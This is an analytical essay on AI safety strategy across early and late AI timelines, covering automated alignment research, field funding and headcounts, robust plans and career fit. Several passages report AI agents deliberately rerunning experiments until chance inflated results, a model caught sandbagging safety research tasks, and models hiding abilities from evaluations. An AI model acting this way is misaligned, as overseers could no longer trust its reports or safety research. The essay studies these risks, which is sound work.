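The better-equipped later researchers may mostly be AI systems, which already do well on safety problems with a clear score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a stand-in for the problem of supervising AI smarter than people, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The score measures how much of the strong model's ability survives the weak model's mistakes. In seven days, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best performance. The AI agents closed 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 in its normal training process.

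In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known problems in small models, such as deception and flattery. For seven of the problems, they also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, in 6.4 hours on average.

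The comparison is biased in the agents' favor because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds a test closer to real development, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 until its alignment score nearly matched that of the model Anthropic released.

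AI systems do much worse when they have to come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of AI chip time each and asked for a new training method as good as a recently published human method they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

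Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance made their methods look better, and their records show that they did so deliberately. The human paper was probably in the training data of the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they still fell short of its result.

Other tests support the same conclusion. The agent-written papers that Kapoor and colleagues' expert reviewers rejected scored 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, from planning research to graphic design, and the leading models averaged 65%.

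None of this shows what AI will be able to do in 2040, and progress has been fast. But the evidence bears on the argument for waiting, because late arrival usually means AI turned out to be hard to build. In that case, AI that can do open-ended research will come late too, perhaps only shortly before dangerous AI. Later researchers could count on many years of AI help with measurable tasks, but not with the rest. Forethought is more hopeful, because it expects progress to be slower in late futures even after AI can do AI research. People might then have a long time to hire as many human-level AI workers as they can pay for.

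Later researchers would also need to be able to trust the work that AI agents do for them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that these agents could mislead people about safety without intending sabotage. Much safety research involves judgments that people are bad at checking, such as whether a result on a weak model applies to a stronger one. Developers train the agents to produce work that reviewers approve, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

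The mistakes may also have a common cause. If five independent tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If the tests share one faulty assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. In most sciences later work corrects such errors, but in AI safety the correction might come only after a company has deployed the dangerous model.

AI systems can also fail on purpose. frmsaul (2026) reports in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. So people have to develop ways of checking automated safety research before they can rely on it, and they can't leave that job to systems they can't yet check.

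In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from working out what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. He expects AI to take over the experiments first, because they need the same skills as the capabilities research that companies are already automating. He therefore sees little reason for safety researchers to speed up that automation. But as experiments become easier to run, deciding what they should measure becomes more valuable.

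The argument for waiting therefore depends more on the type of work than on when advanced AI arrives. If AI can soon tune training methods for a few dollars an hour, tuning them by hand in 2027 is redundant whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2045. Deciding what to measure keeps most of its value in both cases, at least until AI can do that well too. frmsaul wants a large public benchmark of safety research tasks to find out when that happens. It would show people which tasks they can already hand over to AI and make it easier to notice a model that is deliberately underperforming.

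## Who works on the discounted futures

Judging how crowded a future is requires knowing how much staff and money it already gets, and nobody has published those figures. A forum writer who compared strategies for short and long timelines suggested measuring how the AI safety community divides its effort between them. Existing counts of staff, papers and grants are sorted only by organization, method or topic. They are fairly informative about misuse, less so about concentrated power and the grimmest futures, and barely informative about futures where advanced AI arrives late.

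### People and papers

A forum writer who listed AI safety organizations in 2025 estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same writer's estimate for 2022 was 400 people in all. These estimates imply growth of about 40% a year, compared with the 10–25% that Forethought estimates for effective altruism. A more thorough search may explain some of the increase.

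The writer guessed most staff numbers from websites, and readers corrected them both up and down. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical staff there, rather than the 10 listed, and said that many Chinese groups were missing. An employee of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on transformative AI.

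Only 35 people on the list, about 3% of the total, work at Pause AI, ControlAI and MIRI, which campaign for a halt or strict limits on the most advanced AI. Some staff elsewhere do similar work, but few people seem to work full-time on a halt, even though it is what many of the most pessimistic people in the field want most.

Another group had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. It classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers, which rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. About a third of the safety papers deal with attacks on models, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior, or safeguards. Much of that work makes models harder to misuse, so misuse gets plenty of research.

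The same data include only 9 papers on AI control and 26 on policy. People in those areas mostly publish reports and forum posts instead of conference papers, so these counts don't prove neglect.

Most of the growth came from researchers outside the organizations and funders that specialize in AI safety. The group found a link to such an organization or funder in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could check. It estimates that it missed about a tenth of the links, too few to change the trend. The crowding term has to include these outside researchers, but a headcount of AI safety organizations leaves most of them out.

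### Money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. The six largest are:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main interests in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, security, policy, training and new organizations |
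| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Defenses against biological and cyber attacks, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advice to large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Safety and international cooperation in Asia and Europe |
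| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Extinction risk from AI, including ways to restrict AI |

All 13 together come to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so its view of which futures matter has more influence than everyone else's combined. Many organizations also depend on it. According to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, there is often no other funder who could replace a grantee's main one.

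Some of the smaller sums go through people who expect catastrophe. Jaan Tallinn, who started the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmaking with his own money, wants speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, has Yudkowsky and Soares among its 15 evaluators. Only the German GTR AI Safety Fund lists power concentration as an aim, and it is one of six topics sharing about $10 million this year.

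The largest funder provides the closest thing to a breakdown by timeline. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a team, created in 2025, that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The funder's other AI teams specialize by theme and hedge across timelines. The piece mentions no team for late arrival, but the head of this grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI comes late.

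That could well be right, and it is one reason it would be hard to count work by timeline. A funder may pay for a training program because AI seems close, and the people it trains may do their best work in 2045. Sorting grants by the funder's motive would count the program as work on early arrival, while sorting them by when the benefits come would count much of it as work on late arrival.

Some projects can pay off only if AI comes late. One advocate of reprogenetics, the use of reproductive technology to have children with higher intelligence, wrote on a forum that funders had said several times that advanced AI was coming too soon for it to matter. This is one person's account, it names no funders, and its author wants more funding for the field. The advocate replied that the exact probability matters a lot. If there is a 90% chance of such AI within 20 years, a project that needs longer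 can help in at most 10% of cases. With a 40% chance, it can help in up to 60%, which makes it six times as valuable. As a counterexample to the refusals, Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a $2–4 million round for human self-enhancement and empowerment in 2026.

Far more money may be coming. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. That is about 60 times what the 13 funders expect to give this year. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows which causes they will choose.

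This money depends on the success of AI companies, as Stan (2026) also points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. If AI arrives late because progress stalls, those companies' shares will probably fall. People who expect late arrival to be crowded may therefore be counting on money that would shrink in that future. Donors can avoid some of this loss by selling their shares early and setting the money aside.

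### Two surveys from February 2026

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked the leaders in the field who attended whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various problems, and published the answers of the 59 who consented. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), people using AI to take over averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Making the future better averaged +0.51, and takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

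The last figure combines two groups with different views. Respondents who gave even odds of human-level AI by 2032 or earlier leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned clearly toward less. This fits Forethought's advice to match the kind of work to the arrival date. But neither group had to say how much effort should go to early arrival and how much to late arrival.

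William MacAskill ran a smaller survey of 16 respondents at the same summit. He asked them to rank nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work productively on anything.

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
| 3 (tied) | AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
| 3 (tied) | How to govern the world after human-level AI |
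| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character that developers give AI systems |
| 7 | The wellbeing and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that can't communicate) |
| 9 | Governance of space |

MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that the people who filled out the form probably weren't typical. He also co-wrote some of the main arguments for working on futures without AI takeover. The ranking shows only the order of the areas, so the top two could be almost level or far apart.

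The larger survey has a similar weakness. One researcher objected that the organizers had invited people who already shared a set of views, and that widely read memos at the event had promoted work on human takeover. He guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. An organizer replied that attendees had voted the memos up themselves, and that many probably took the survey before reading them. The objection about who was invited still holds, because the organizers chose the guests before anyone wrote a memo.

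The surveys are good evidence that some influential people think power concentration gets too little work, but weaker evidence that they are right. A forum writer asked why so many people had shifted toward this problem and heard that alignment looked more promising than it used to and that American politics looked worse. The writer also suspected social causes, such as concentrated power being easier to explain to outsiders than extinction.

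### Power concentration, in general and through AI

Few people in AI safety need to work on a problem that others already cover, but only if those others work on the same problem, have enough capacity, share what they learn, and are not assuming that somebody else is doing the work.

Power concentration only partly meets the first two of these. According to 80,000 Hours, many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work on power concentration in general, but it knows of only "a few dozen" who work on the extreme form that AI could bring, and fewer still who do so full-time. As of September 2025, it knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. In the same year, Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training.

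If "a few dozen" means 36, about 30 times as many people worked at AI safety organizations as on extreme power concentration. This is consistent with MacAskill's guess that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labor. If returns are logarithmic and the problems are equally important and tractable, the next person would do about 30 times as much good working on power concentration as on the average AI safety problem.

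But that calculation leaves out people who work on concentration of power in general. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20,000 of them and that 1% of their work would also help against AI-enabled concentration of power. That adds the equivalent of 200 people, and the advantage falls from a factor of 30 to about 5. If 10% of their work would help, power concentration is more crowded than AI safety. So whether power concentration is neglected depends mostly on how much of this general work would still help once AI can replace officials, workers and soldiers.

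Some of this work would clearly be done even without concern about AI, because whistleblower protections, open government contracts and independent courts make it harder for anyone to seize power. But an election monitor has no reason to learn how to check an AI model for a secret loyalty. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centers in several democracies so that no single country controls the supply of AI, a proposal that falls between foreign policy and competition law.

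An agency responsible for a problem may still lack the expertise to handle it. In a scenario invented by 80,000 Hours, a president tries to block a merger between two AI companies, which is ordinary antitrust work. The proposal is dropped after economic models predict that blocking the merger would lead to collapse. One of the merging companies had supplied the AI systems behind those models. An antitrust lawyer could judge the merger, but someone else would have to check the AI systems.

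The general community has the people, but the AI community has most of the knowledge. Only a few dozen people could connect the two, and that group has little room to grow quickly. 80,000 Hours says that there aren't many jobs in the area and that it doesn't yet know which approaches work.

### Biosecurity, labor economics and national security

Biosecurity is the most convincing example of another community covering a discounted future, because most of its ordinary work helps whether or not an attacker used AI. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity funding has also grown quickly, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has hired a head of bio-resilience.

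This works partly because the same people fund both fields. A funder that follows AI closely can ask biosecurity grantees to prepare for much stronger AI, and can see when the two fields overlap. A mistake by that funder would also affect both fields. One respondent to the summit survey thought national security agencies would soon handle AI-enabled bioterrorism and wanted the community to put less into it, which is sensible if the agencies do handle it.

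Labor economics research is also funded, but it addresses a different problem. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions the company's $200 million commitment to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, which is 50 times the public grant round on power concentration. The company also plans a fund, starting with 5% of its shares, that might give money directly to groups of people. The company does plan for much stronger AI, since it says the pace of progress may call for bolder measures.

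These programs mostly aim to protect people's incomes, but cash payments wouldn't restore the influence people lose when nobody needs their labor. Economists who study wages might help by noticing the change early. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so the fund can't campaign for laws that would spread power more widely. A company that might itself gain too much power is also an awkward sponsor for such a campaign.

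People in national security are at least thinking about catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of national security experts, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

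Worry among former officials doesn't show that agencies have changed their plans, and the title suggests they haven't changed them enough. Military and intelligence services also can't be the only ones guarding against power concentration, because they could themselves carry out a coup. They are better placed to handle terrorism, where their interests and the public's are the same.

Academic AI researchers, who write most of the safety papers, may not be planning for much stronger AI. In a survey of 475 members of the main American association for AI research, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. The survey came out before the rapid progress of 2026, so many members may have changed their minds. Someone who still holds that view can do excellent work on preventing today's misuse, but has little reason to ask whether a safeguard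 would stop a far more capable system.

Other communities that AI safety relies on can also shrink. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants went to AI, 7% to biosecurity and under 1% to other global catastrophes. Its author has the impression that the fund used to give more to work on nuclear war and on surviving large disasters. If transformative AI is 20 years away, those dangers have 20 more years to do harm, and people who move to AI because it seems imminent make that future worse.

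### Relying on effort nobody has checked

Even groups that want to divide the work sensibly often can't see what the others are doing. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public database left out a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalizing over $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but it hadn't published a list of them by November. A donor looking for gaps could easily fund something that already has money, or skip a problem because a large grant seems likely to cover it.

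The second mistake is worse when everyone makes it. Suppose five groups could take on a problem, and each has a 20% chance of doing so because it expects the others to. Each group then sees a 59% chance that at least one of the other four will act, but there is a 33% chance that none of the five will. If the groups become more confident in each other and each one's chance drops to 10%, the chance that nobody acts rises to 59%.

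Something like this could easily happen with coups. AI safety researchers may assume that courts and generals would stop one, while lawyers assume that AI companies test their models for hidden loyalties. Expected donations can have the same effect if people put off a project because they think Anthropic's new millionaires will pay for it. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because organizations need time to hire and plan.

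Before leaving a problem to others, a person can ask who is working on it, with what budget, and whether they expect much stronger AI. If nobody is known to be working on it, the problem may need a new organization. Coefficient Giving, which says there are "critical, basic problems that no one owns," is looking for people to found such organizations through *Project Tailwind*. According to Manifund, the project's grants start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million. Money may not be enough, though, since attendees at the February summit broadly agreed that the field needs talent more than funding.

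## Work that keeps its value across many futures

People who can't tell which future is coming, or who else is preparing for it, often look for work that would help in any future. They call such work *robust*, but the word has at least three meanings, which can lead to different choices.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Suppose transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving early and a 40% chance of arriving late. Three plans might prevent a catastrophe. One suits early arrival, one suits late arrival, and a general plan helps a little in both cases.

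| Plan | Chance of success if AI arrives early | Chance of success if AI arrives late | Overall chance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plan | 60% | 0% | 36% | 60 points |
| Late plan | 0% | 60% | 24% | 60 points |
| General plan | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40 points |

*Regret* here means how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the future that actually happens. If AI arrives late, the early plan achieves nothing, while the late plan would have had a 60% chance of success, so the early plan's regret is 60 percentage points.

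Someone who wants the best average result over all futures should choose the early plan. Someone who wants the smallest possible regret should choose the general plan, which is the only one that helps in both futures and never falls more than 40 points short. A funder who can pay for two plans and wants at least one to succeed should choose the early and late plans. That pair has a 60% chance of success whenever AI arrives, compared with 49% overall for the early and general plans.

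Choosing by regret has the advantage of not requiring probabilities, but it also ignores them when people have them. If early arrival were 95% likely, the rule would still recommend the general plan, with its 20% chance, over the early plan, with 57%. The recommendation also depends on which other plans exist. Removing the late plan, which the rule never recommended, would switch its recommendation to the early plan, because the early plan's largest regret would then be 20 points and the general plan's 40.

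Ord thinks regret distorts people's plans. The episode summary of his interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), lists "choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact" among 14 common mistakes. In the interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he imagines finishing a book manuscript and then seeing transformative AI arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would enormously regret the years he spent on it, but he doesn't think the chance of feeling "like a chump" is a good reason not to write the book.

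The feeling he describes differs from the regret in the table. Suppose a quick project does 1 unit of good, and a five-year project does 10 if it finishes before AI arrives and none otherwise. If AI arrives first, choosing the long project loses 1 unit. If it doesn't, choosing the quick one loses 9. The rule of smallest regret therefore favors the long project, and so does expected value at Ord's 20% chance of early arrival (8 units against 1). People may still avoid the long project because a useless manuscript would pain them more than never having written the book.

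Ord's preference is closest to the pair of plans that wouldn't both fail in the same future. He says that if experts disagree about whether a volcano will erupt within a year or in more than ten, the town below needs an evacuation plan and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. He wants governments to prepare for every date that experts find credible, but he doesn't think each individual has to, as long as different people prepare for different dates.

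### Breadth-first plans

Michael Dickens applies similar reasoning to AI safety in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*. A *depth-first* plan is a chain of steps that each depend on some condition, so the whole plan fails if any one condition is false. A *breadth-first* plan combines actions that depend on different conditions, so some can still work when others fail.

His main example of a depth-first plan is Google's safety plan from April 2025, which he considers the best from any leading AI company. He lists eight of the conditions it needs:

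- AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
- Once stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to develop safeguards.
- Google or somebody else can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
- Tests reveal dangerous abilities when a model has them.
- Google can align the AI systems that help with alignment research, or spot their misalignment, or oversee them well enough that it doesn't matter.
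- Google spends enough computing power on alignment research instead of something more profitable.
- AI that is useful enough to solve alignment isn't yet an existential threat.
- AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

If each condition has a 90% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or 43%. They probably aren't independent, since a sudden jump in ability, for example, would also leave too little time for safeguards. The chance that all eight hold is 90% if they always hold or fail together, and 20% if no two ever fail at the same time.

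The condition about aligning the AI assistants is less fragile than it looks because it can be met in three ways. If each has a 50% chance of working and they are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one works. Dickens wants more of this kind of breadth. Google's plan has some, since it includes AI control in case alignment fails.

Suppose three plans each depend on eight conditions and have a 43% chance of success. If they share no conditions, the chance that at least one works is 82%. If they share four of the eight, it drops to 63%. Three companies with separate plans might therefore add little safety if all three rely on the same tests for dangerous abilities. In some futures, every plan may fail. One of Dickens's readers gives the example of an AI that becomes vastly superhuman within a single 16-hour training run, with no warning, though the reader doesn't expect this.

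Working on several plans also leaves fewer people for the best one. If splitting the staff among three independent plans cuts each plan's chance of success below about 17%, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than that of a single plan with a 43% chance.

A plan whose policies each work across many AI futures can still fail for ordinary political reasons if it needs all of them. *AI Preparedness*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, considers more than 40 policies for Europe and keeps 20 that do well in five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own research. It warns governments not to pick and choose, because missing components would undermine the whole. If all 20 are necessary, and governments have an independent 95% chance of carrying out each one, they have a 36% chance of carrying out the whole list.

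### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

Dickens calls *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* the broadest published plan. In it, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate the risks of each.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
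| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

An *Off Switch* is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Countries could build one without agreeing to use it. A *Halt* would mean using it, perhaps for decades. In the *US National Project*, the American government races to build superintelligence and then controls AI development everywhere. *Light-Touch* resembles the present, with companies in charge and little regulation. Under *Threat of Sabotage*, countries keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to disrupt each other's projects.

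Barnett and Scher favor the Off Switch and call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous". The US National Project looks especially depth-first, because they list seven difficult things it has to get right, including keeping its lead, avoiding war and avoiding a power grab by its own leaders. Even at 90% each, the chance of getting all seven right would be 48%, and Barnett and Scher think the odds for some are much lower than 90%.

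They still ask how to make each scenario safer and how to move from it to a better one. They list about 400 research questions. Of the 20 or so they find most exciting, six would help in all four scenarios. These include how much computing power leading AI systems will need, how to protect algorithmic secrets and how to respond to an AI emergency.

The four scenarios differ mostly in their politics. Barnett and Scher expect alignment to be very difficult in all of them, so the ratings are of little use for judging a future where it turns out to be easy. In that future, a halt would prevent fewer catastrophes and still delay the benefits of AI. Barnett and Scher reply that an Off Switch would also help against terrorism and international conflict, which is a good reason to build one but a weaker reason to use it for decades.

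### Six candidates

Convergence Analysis, which uses scenarios to study AI strategy, thinks an ideal strategy would work in every scenario but that most will work only in some. The table gives rough judgments of how useful six kinds of work would be under different conditions.

| Work | AI arrives by 2028 | AI arrives after 2035 | High P(doom) because companies rush | Alignment is easy | Alignment is beyond present methods |
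|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | High | High | Some | High | Some |
| Transparency and whistleblower rules | Some | High | Some | High | Some |
| Independent evaluation | High | Some | Some | Some | Low |
| Technical capacity in government | Low | High | Some | High | Some |
| Verification of international agreements | Low | High | High | Some | High |
| Training people | Low | High | Some | Some | Some |

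Information security is arguably one of the most robust kinds of work. Barnett and Scher expect foreign governments to steal advanced models because AI companies won't have strong enough security in time. Theft would give more actors the ability to misuse AI, add competitors to the race, and make a halt harder because there would be more developers to stop. But security could do harm in the Threat of Sabotage scenario, which is stable only if security keeps out terrorists while still letting rival governments see each other's progress and interfere. A government that can no longer see its rivals' progress may assume the worst and attack. Security also does little against a misaligned system that its own developer runs.

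The best evidence for transparency rules is that people with very different expectations about AI support them. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague, who expected AI to match top human experts in the early to mid-2030s, joined Kapoor and Narayanan, who think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They all support disclosure of developers' safety measures, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Their agreement shows that the case for these rules doesn't depend on timelines, but it doesn't show that the rules work. The rules would be close to useless if a government moved the leading project into a secret facility. In a race between countries, detailed disclosures could help a rival catch up.

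Independent evaluation can start immediately, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can check a company's claims about its own safety. The evidence against relying on evaluation is also strong. The same five people agree that evaluations often miss misalignment, and two of Dickens's eight conditions are about recognizing danger. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass, and tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If models learn to hide their abilities and the tests catch only 10%, that chance rises to about 9%. Officials who still think it's 2% may release a model they would have held back without a test.

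The case for technical capacity in government is that most other policies depend on it. CFG lists hiring AI experts at close to industry pay among its six most urgent measures, because governments can't carry out the rest without them. Kokotajlo, Kapoor and their co-authors also want governments to build expertise. If AI transforms the world within a year or so, most of these experts will arrive too late. In a US National Project, the experts could do harm by making the government better able to race and an official who controls them better able to seize power.

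Verification matters most if governments want a halt but don't trust each other. Ord suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections, or an agreement between two countries to destroy equal amounts of computing capacity. CFG thinks Europe could offer verification as a neutral broker. These measures take years to set up, so they would do little if advanced AI arrived very early. Verification would also fail if people learned to build dangerous AI with a small number of ordinary chips, because inspectors couldn't watch every such chip. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that authoritarian governments could abuse an Off Switch, and suggest several countries enforce it together.

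Training people is flexible because they can change subjects when the world changes. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, had a record 74 participants in its full-time three-month program, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. That is about 15% of the 500 policy and advocacy staff that a forum writer counted in 2025, though some participants would have entered the field anyway. The benefit can be large over longer periods. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls that ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Recruiting high school and college students is much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027, according to Forethought. Training could also do harm if many graduates join AI companies and speed up the AI race.

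None of the six rates high in every column, but every column has at least one that does, so together they look more robust than any one of them alone. But checking one column at a time misses what happens when conditions combine. If AI arrives by 2028 and alignment is also beyond present methods, evaluation would mislead people, verification wouldn't be ready, and security would help only a little. Convergence Analysis reviews a framework by Kilian and colleagues in which 14 factors produce more than 15 million scenarios. Nobody can check them all, but people can look for the few combinations in which everything on their list fails.

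### Does work on early arrival carry over?

If Greenblatt is right that work on early AI arrival carries over to late arrival better than work on late arrival carries over to early arrival, and that it does little harm if AI arrives late, then work on early arrival is more robust than it looks.

Let p be the probability of early arrival. Let c be the share of an early project's value that carries over if AI arrives late, and d the share of a late project's value that remains if AI arrives early. If both projects would be equally valuable in the future they aim at, the early project is better when:

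p × (1 − d) > (1 − p) × (1 − c)

If neither project carries over, or both carry over equally well, the early project is the better choice only if p is above 50%. If c is 0.6 and d is 0.2, as Greenblatt's claim might suggest, the threshold falls to about 33%.

Some work carries over well to other futures. Forethought agrees that research on early arrival builds a community that can later work on other problems. Detailed plans based on today's techniques and companies carry over less well, as do the monitoring tools in the earlier example, although the people who built the tools keep their skills.

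Late work may also carry over better than Greenblatt thinks. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could guide AIs that do research later. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' judgment about which questions matter. This is a good argument only if AI can do the rest of the research, rather than just run experiments.

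Ord mostly agreed with Greenblatt's claim when Wiblin read it to him, but said it doesn't apply to everyone. His example was the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who is developing an alternative approach to safe AI. If AI arrives next year, the project will probably have been irrelevant. But if governments later consider delaying AI, a credible safer approach would let them do so without giving up its benefits forever. Ord thinks Bengio would be wrong to drop the project for something quicker.

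The reader who objected that the same reasoning has justified racing was disputing Greenblatt's claim that early work does little harm. An AI company can argue that powerful AI is coming soon, that a careful developer should therefore be at the frontier, and that staying there requires building more capable models. If AI would otherwise have arrived late, such work has a negative c. With c at −0.2 and d still at 0.2, the early project is better only if early arrival is more than 60% likely. Even that threshold is too low, because faster development also makes early arrival more likely, and the formula treats p as fixed.

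Another reader thought the objection missed the point, since AI companies exist to build this technology and would do so whatever arguments were available. A third replied that people still choose whether to work for them or fund them. The objection applies strongly to those choices but only weakly to an outside group that builds tests or monitoring tools. People should therefore ask Greenblatt's question about each project, and count a project that speeds up AI as harmful in late futures even if it makes early ones safer.

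### Weak everywhere, or already crowded

A skeptic could say that work which helps in every future probably doesn't help much in any of them, like the general plan with its 20% chance. Some methods of finding robust work do favor such plans. For example, CFG says it preferred robust and tractable policies to highly scenario-specific or politically difficult ones. That makes sense for a single government, which has to deal with whatever happens. But a field with dozens of organizations can support specialists for each future, so the same preference would rule out some of its best options.

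Testing work against a fixed list of scenarios also misses the value of making a good scenario more likely. As Convergence Analysis points out, one actor may be able to change a feature of the world that another has to accept. A diplomat who could bring about an international agreement should care less than a software engineer about whether their work would be useful without one.

Crowding is also a reasonable worry, because work that everyone agrees on should attract more people. In the example with the grim, open and safe futures, general work scored 1.76 times as high as specialized work. With logarithmic returns, it loses that lead once people put more than 1.76 times as much effort into it. A field that grows from 100 to 200 people could pass that threshold within a year or two.

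But people don't always act on the ideas they agree on. CFG rates a unified European capital market as very urgent but politically difficult, and Europe has yet to complete it. Robust ideas can also be cheap and neglected. One of Dickens's readers suggests publishing many stories in which AI systems behave well, for future models to learn from during training. The reader doubts the effect would be large, but the idea doesn't interfere with any other plan, and the only attempt the reader knows of was a grant for $5,000 worth of stories. If the idea has even a tiny chance of working, a funder could reasonably pay for a larger test without taking anyone away from more specialized work.

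## Personal fit and scenario leverage in career choice

The leverage estimates so far describe an average worker, but people's strengths vary and can matter more to their choice of work than differences in leverage between futures.

*Personal fit* is how productive a person would be in a job over the long term, compared with the other people likely to take it. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* multiplies it by the average impact of the job. A person who does the work of three adds three units of effort, so fit is one more factor in the expected-impact sum:

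a person's expected impact = probability of the future × leverage × personal fit

Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and work on early arrival has three times the leverage. Someone who would be average at the early work and three times as good as average at the late work would have the same expected impact in either. If late arrival is twice as likely as early arrival, being 1.5 times as good as average at the late work is enough to match the early work.

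### How much people differ

In ordinary jobs, the top tenth of workers produce about a quarter of all output, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review of research in several fields. That is about three times as much per person as other workers produce. The gaps are larger in research, writing and entrepreneurship. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a study of leading figures in a range of fields, in which the top tenth made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made 15%. The average member of the top tenth therefore made about 17 times as many contributions as the average member of the bottom half.

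These gaps exaggerate what a person can gain by choosing well. Luck alone can produce a few huge winners, as in a lottery. Success can also lead to more success, because people cite papers that others cite and buy books that others buy. A commenter under *How much does performance differ between people* guesses that authors who stay on the bestseller list 25 times as long as the median author there are only a little more talented, even counting the talent of their marketing teams.

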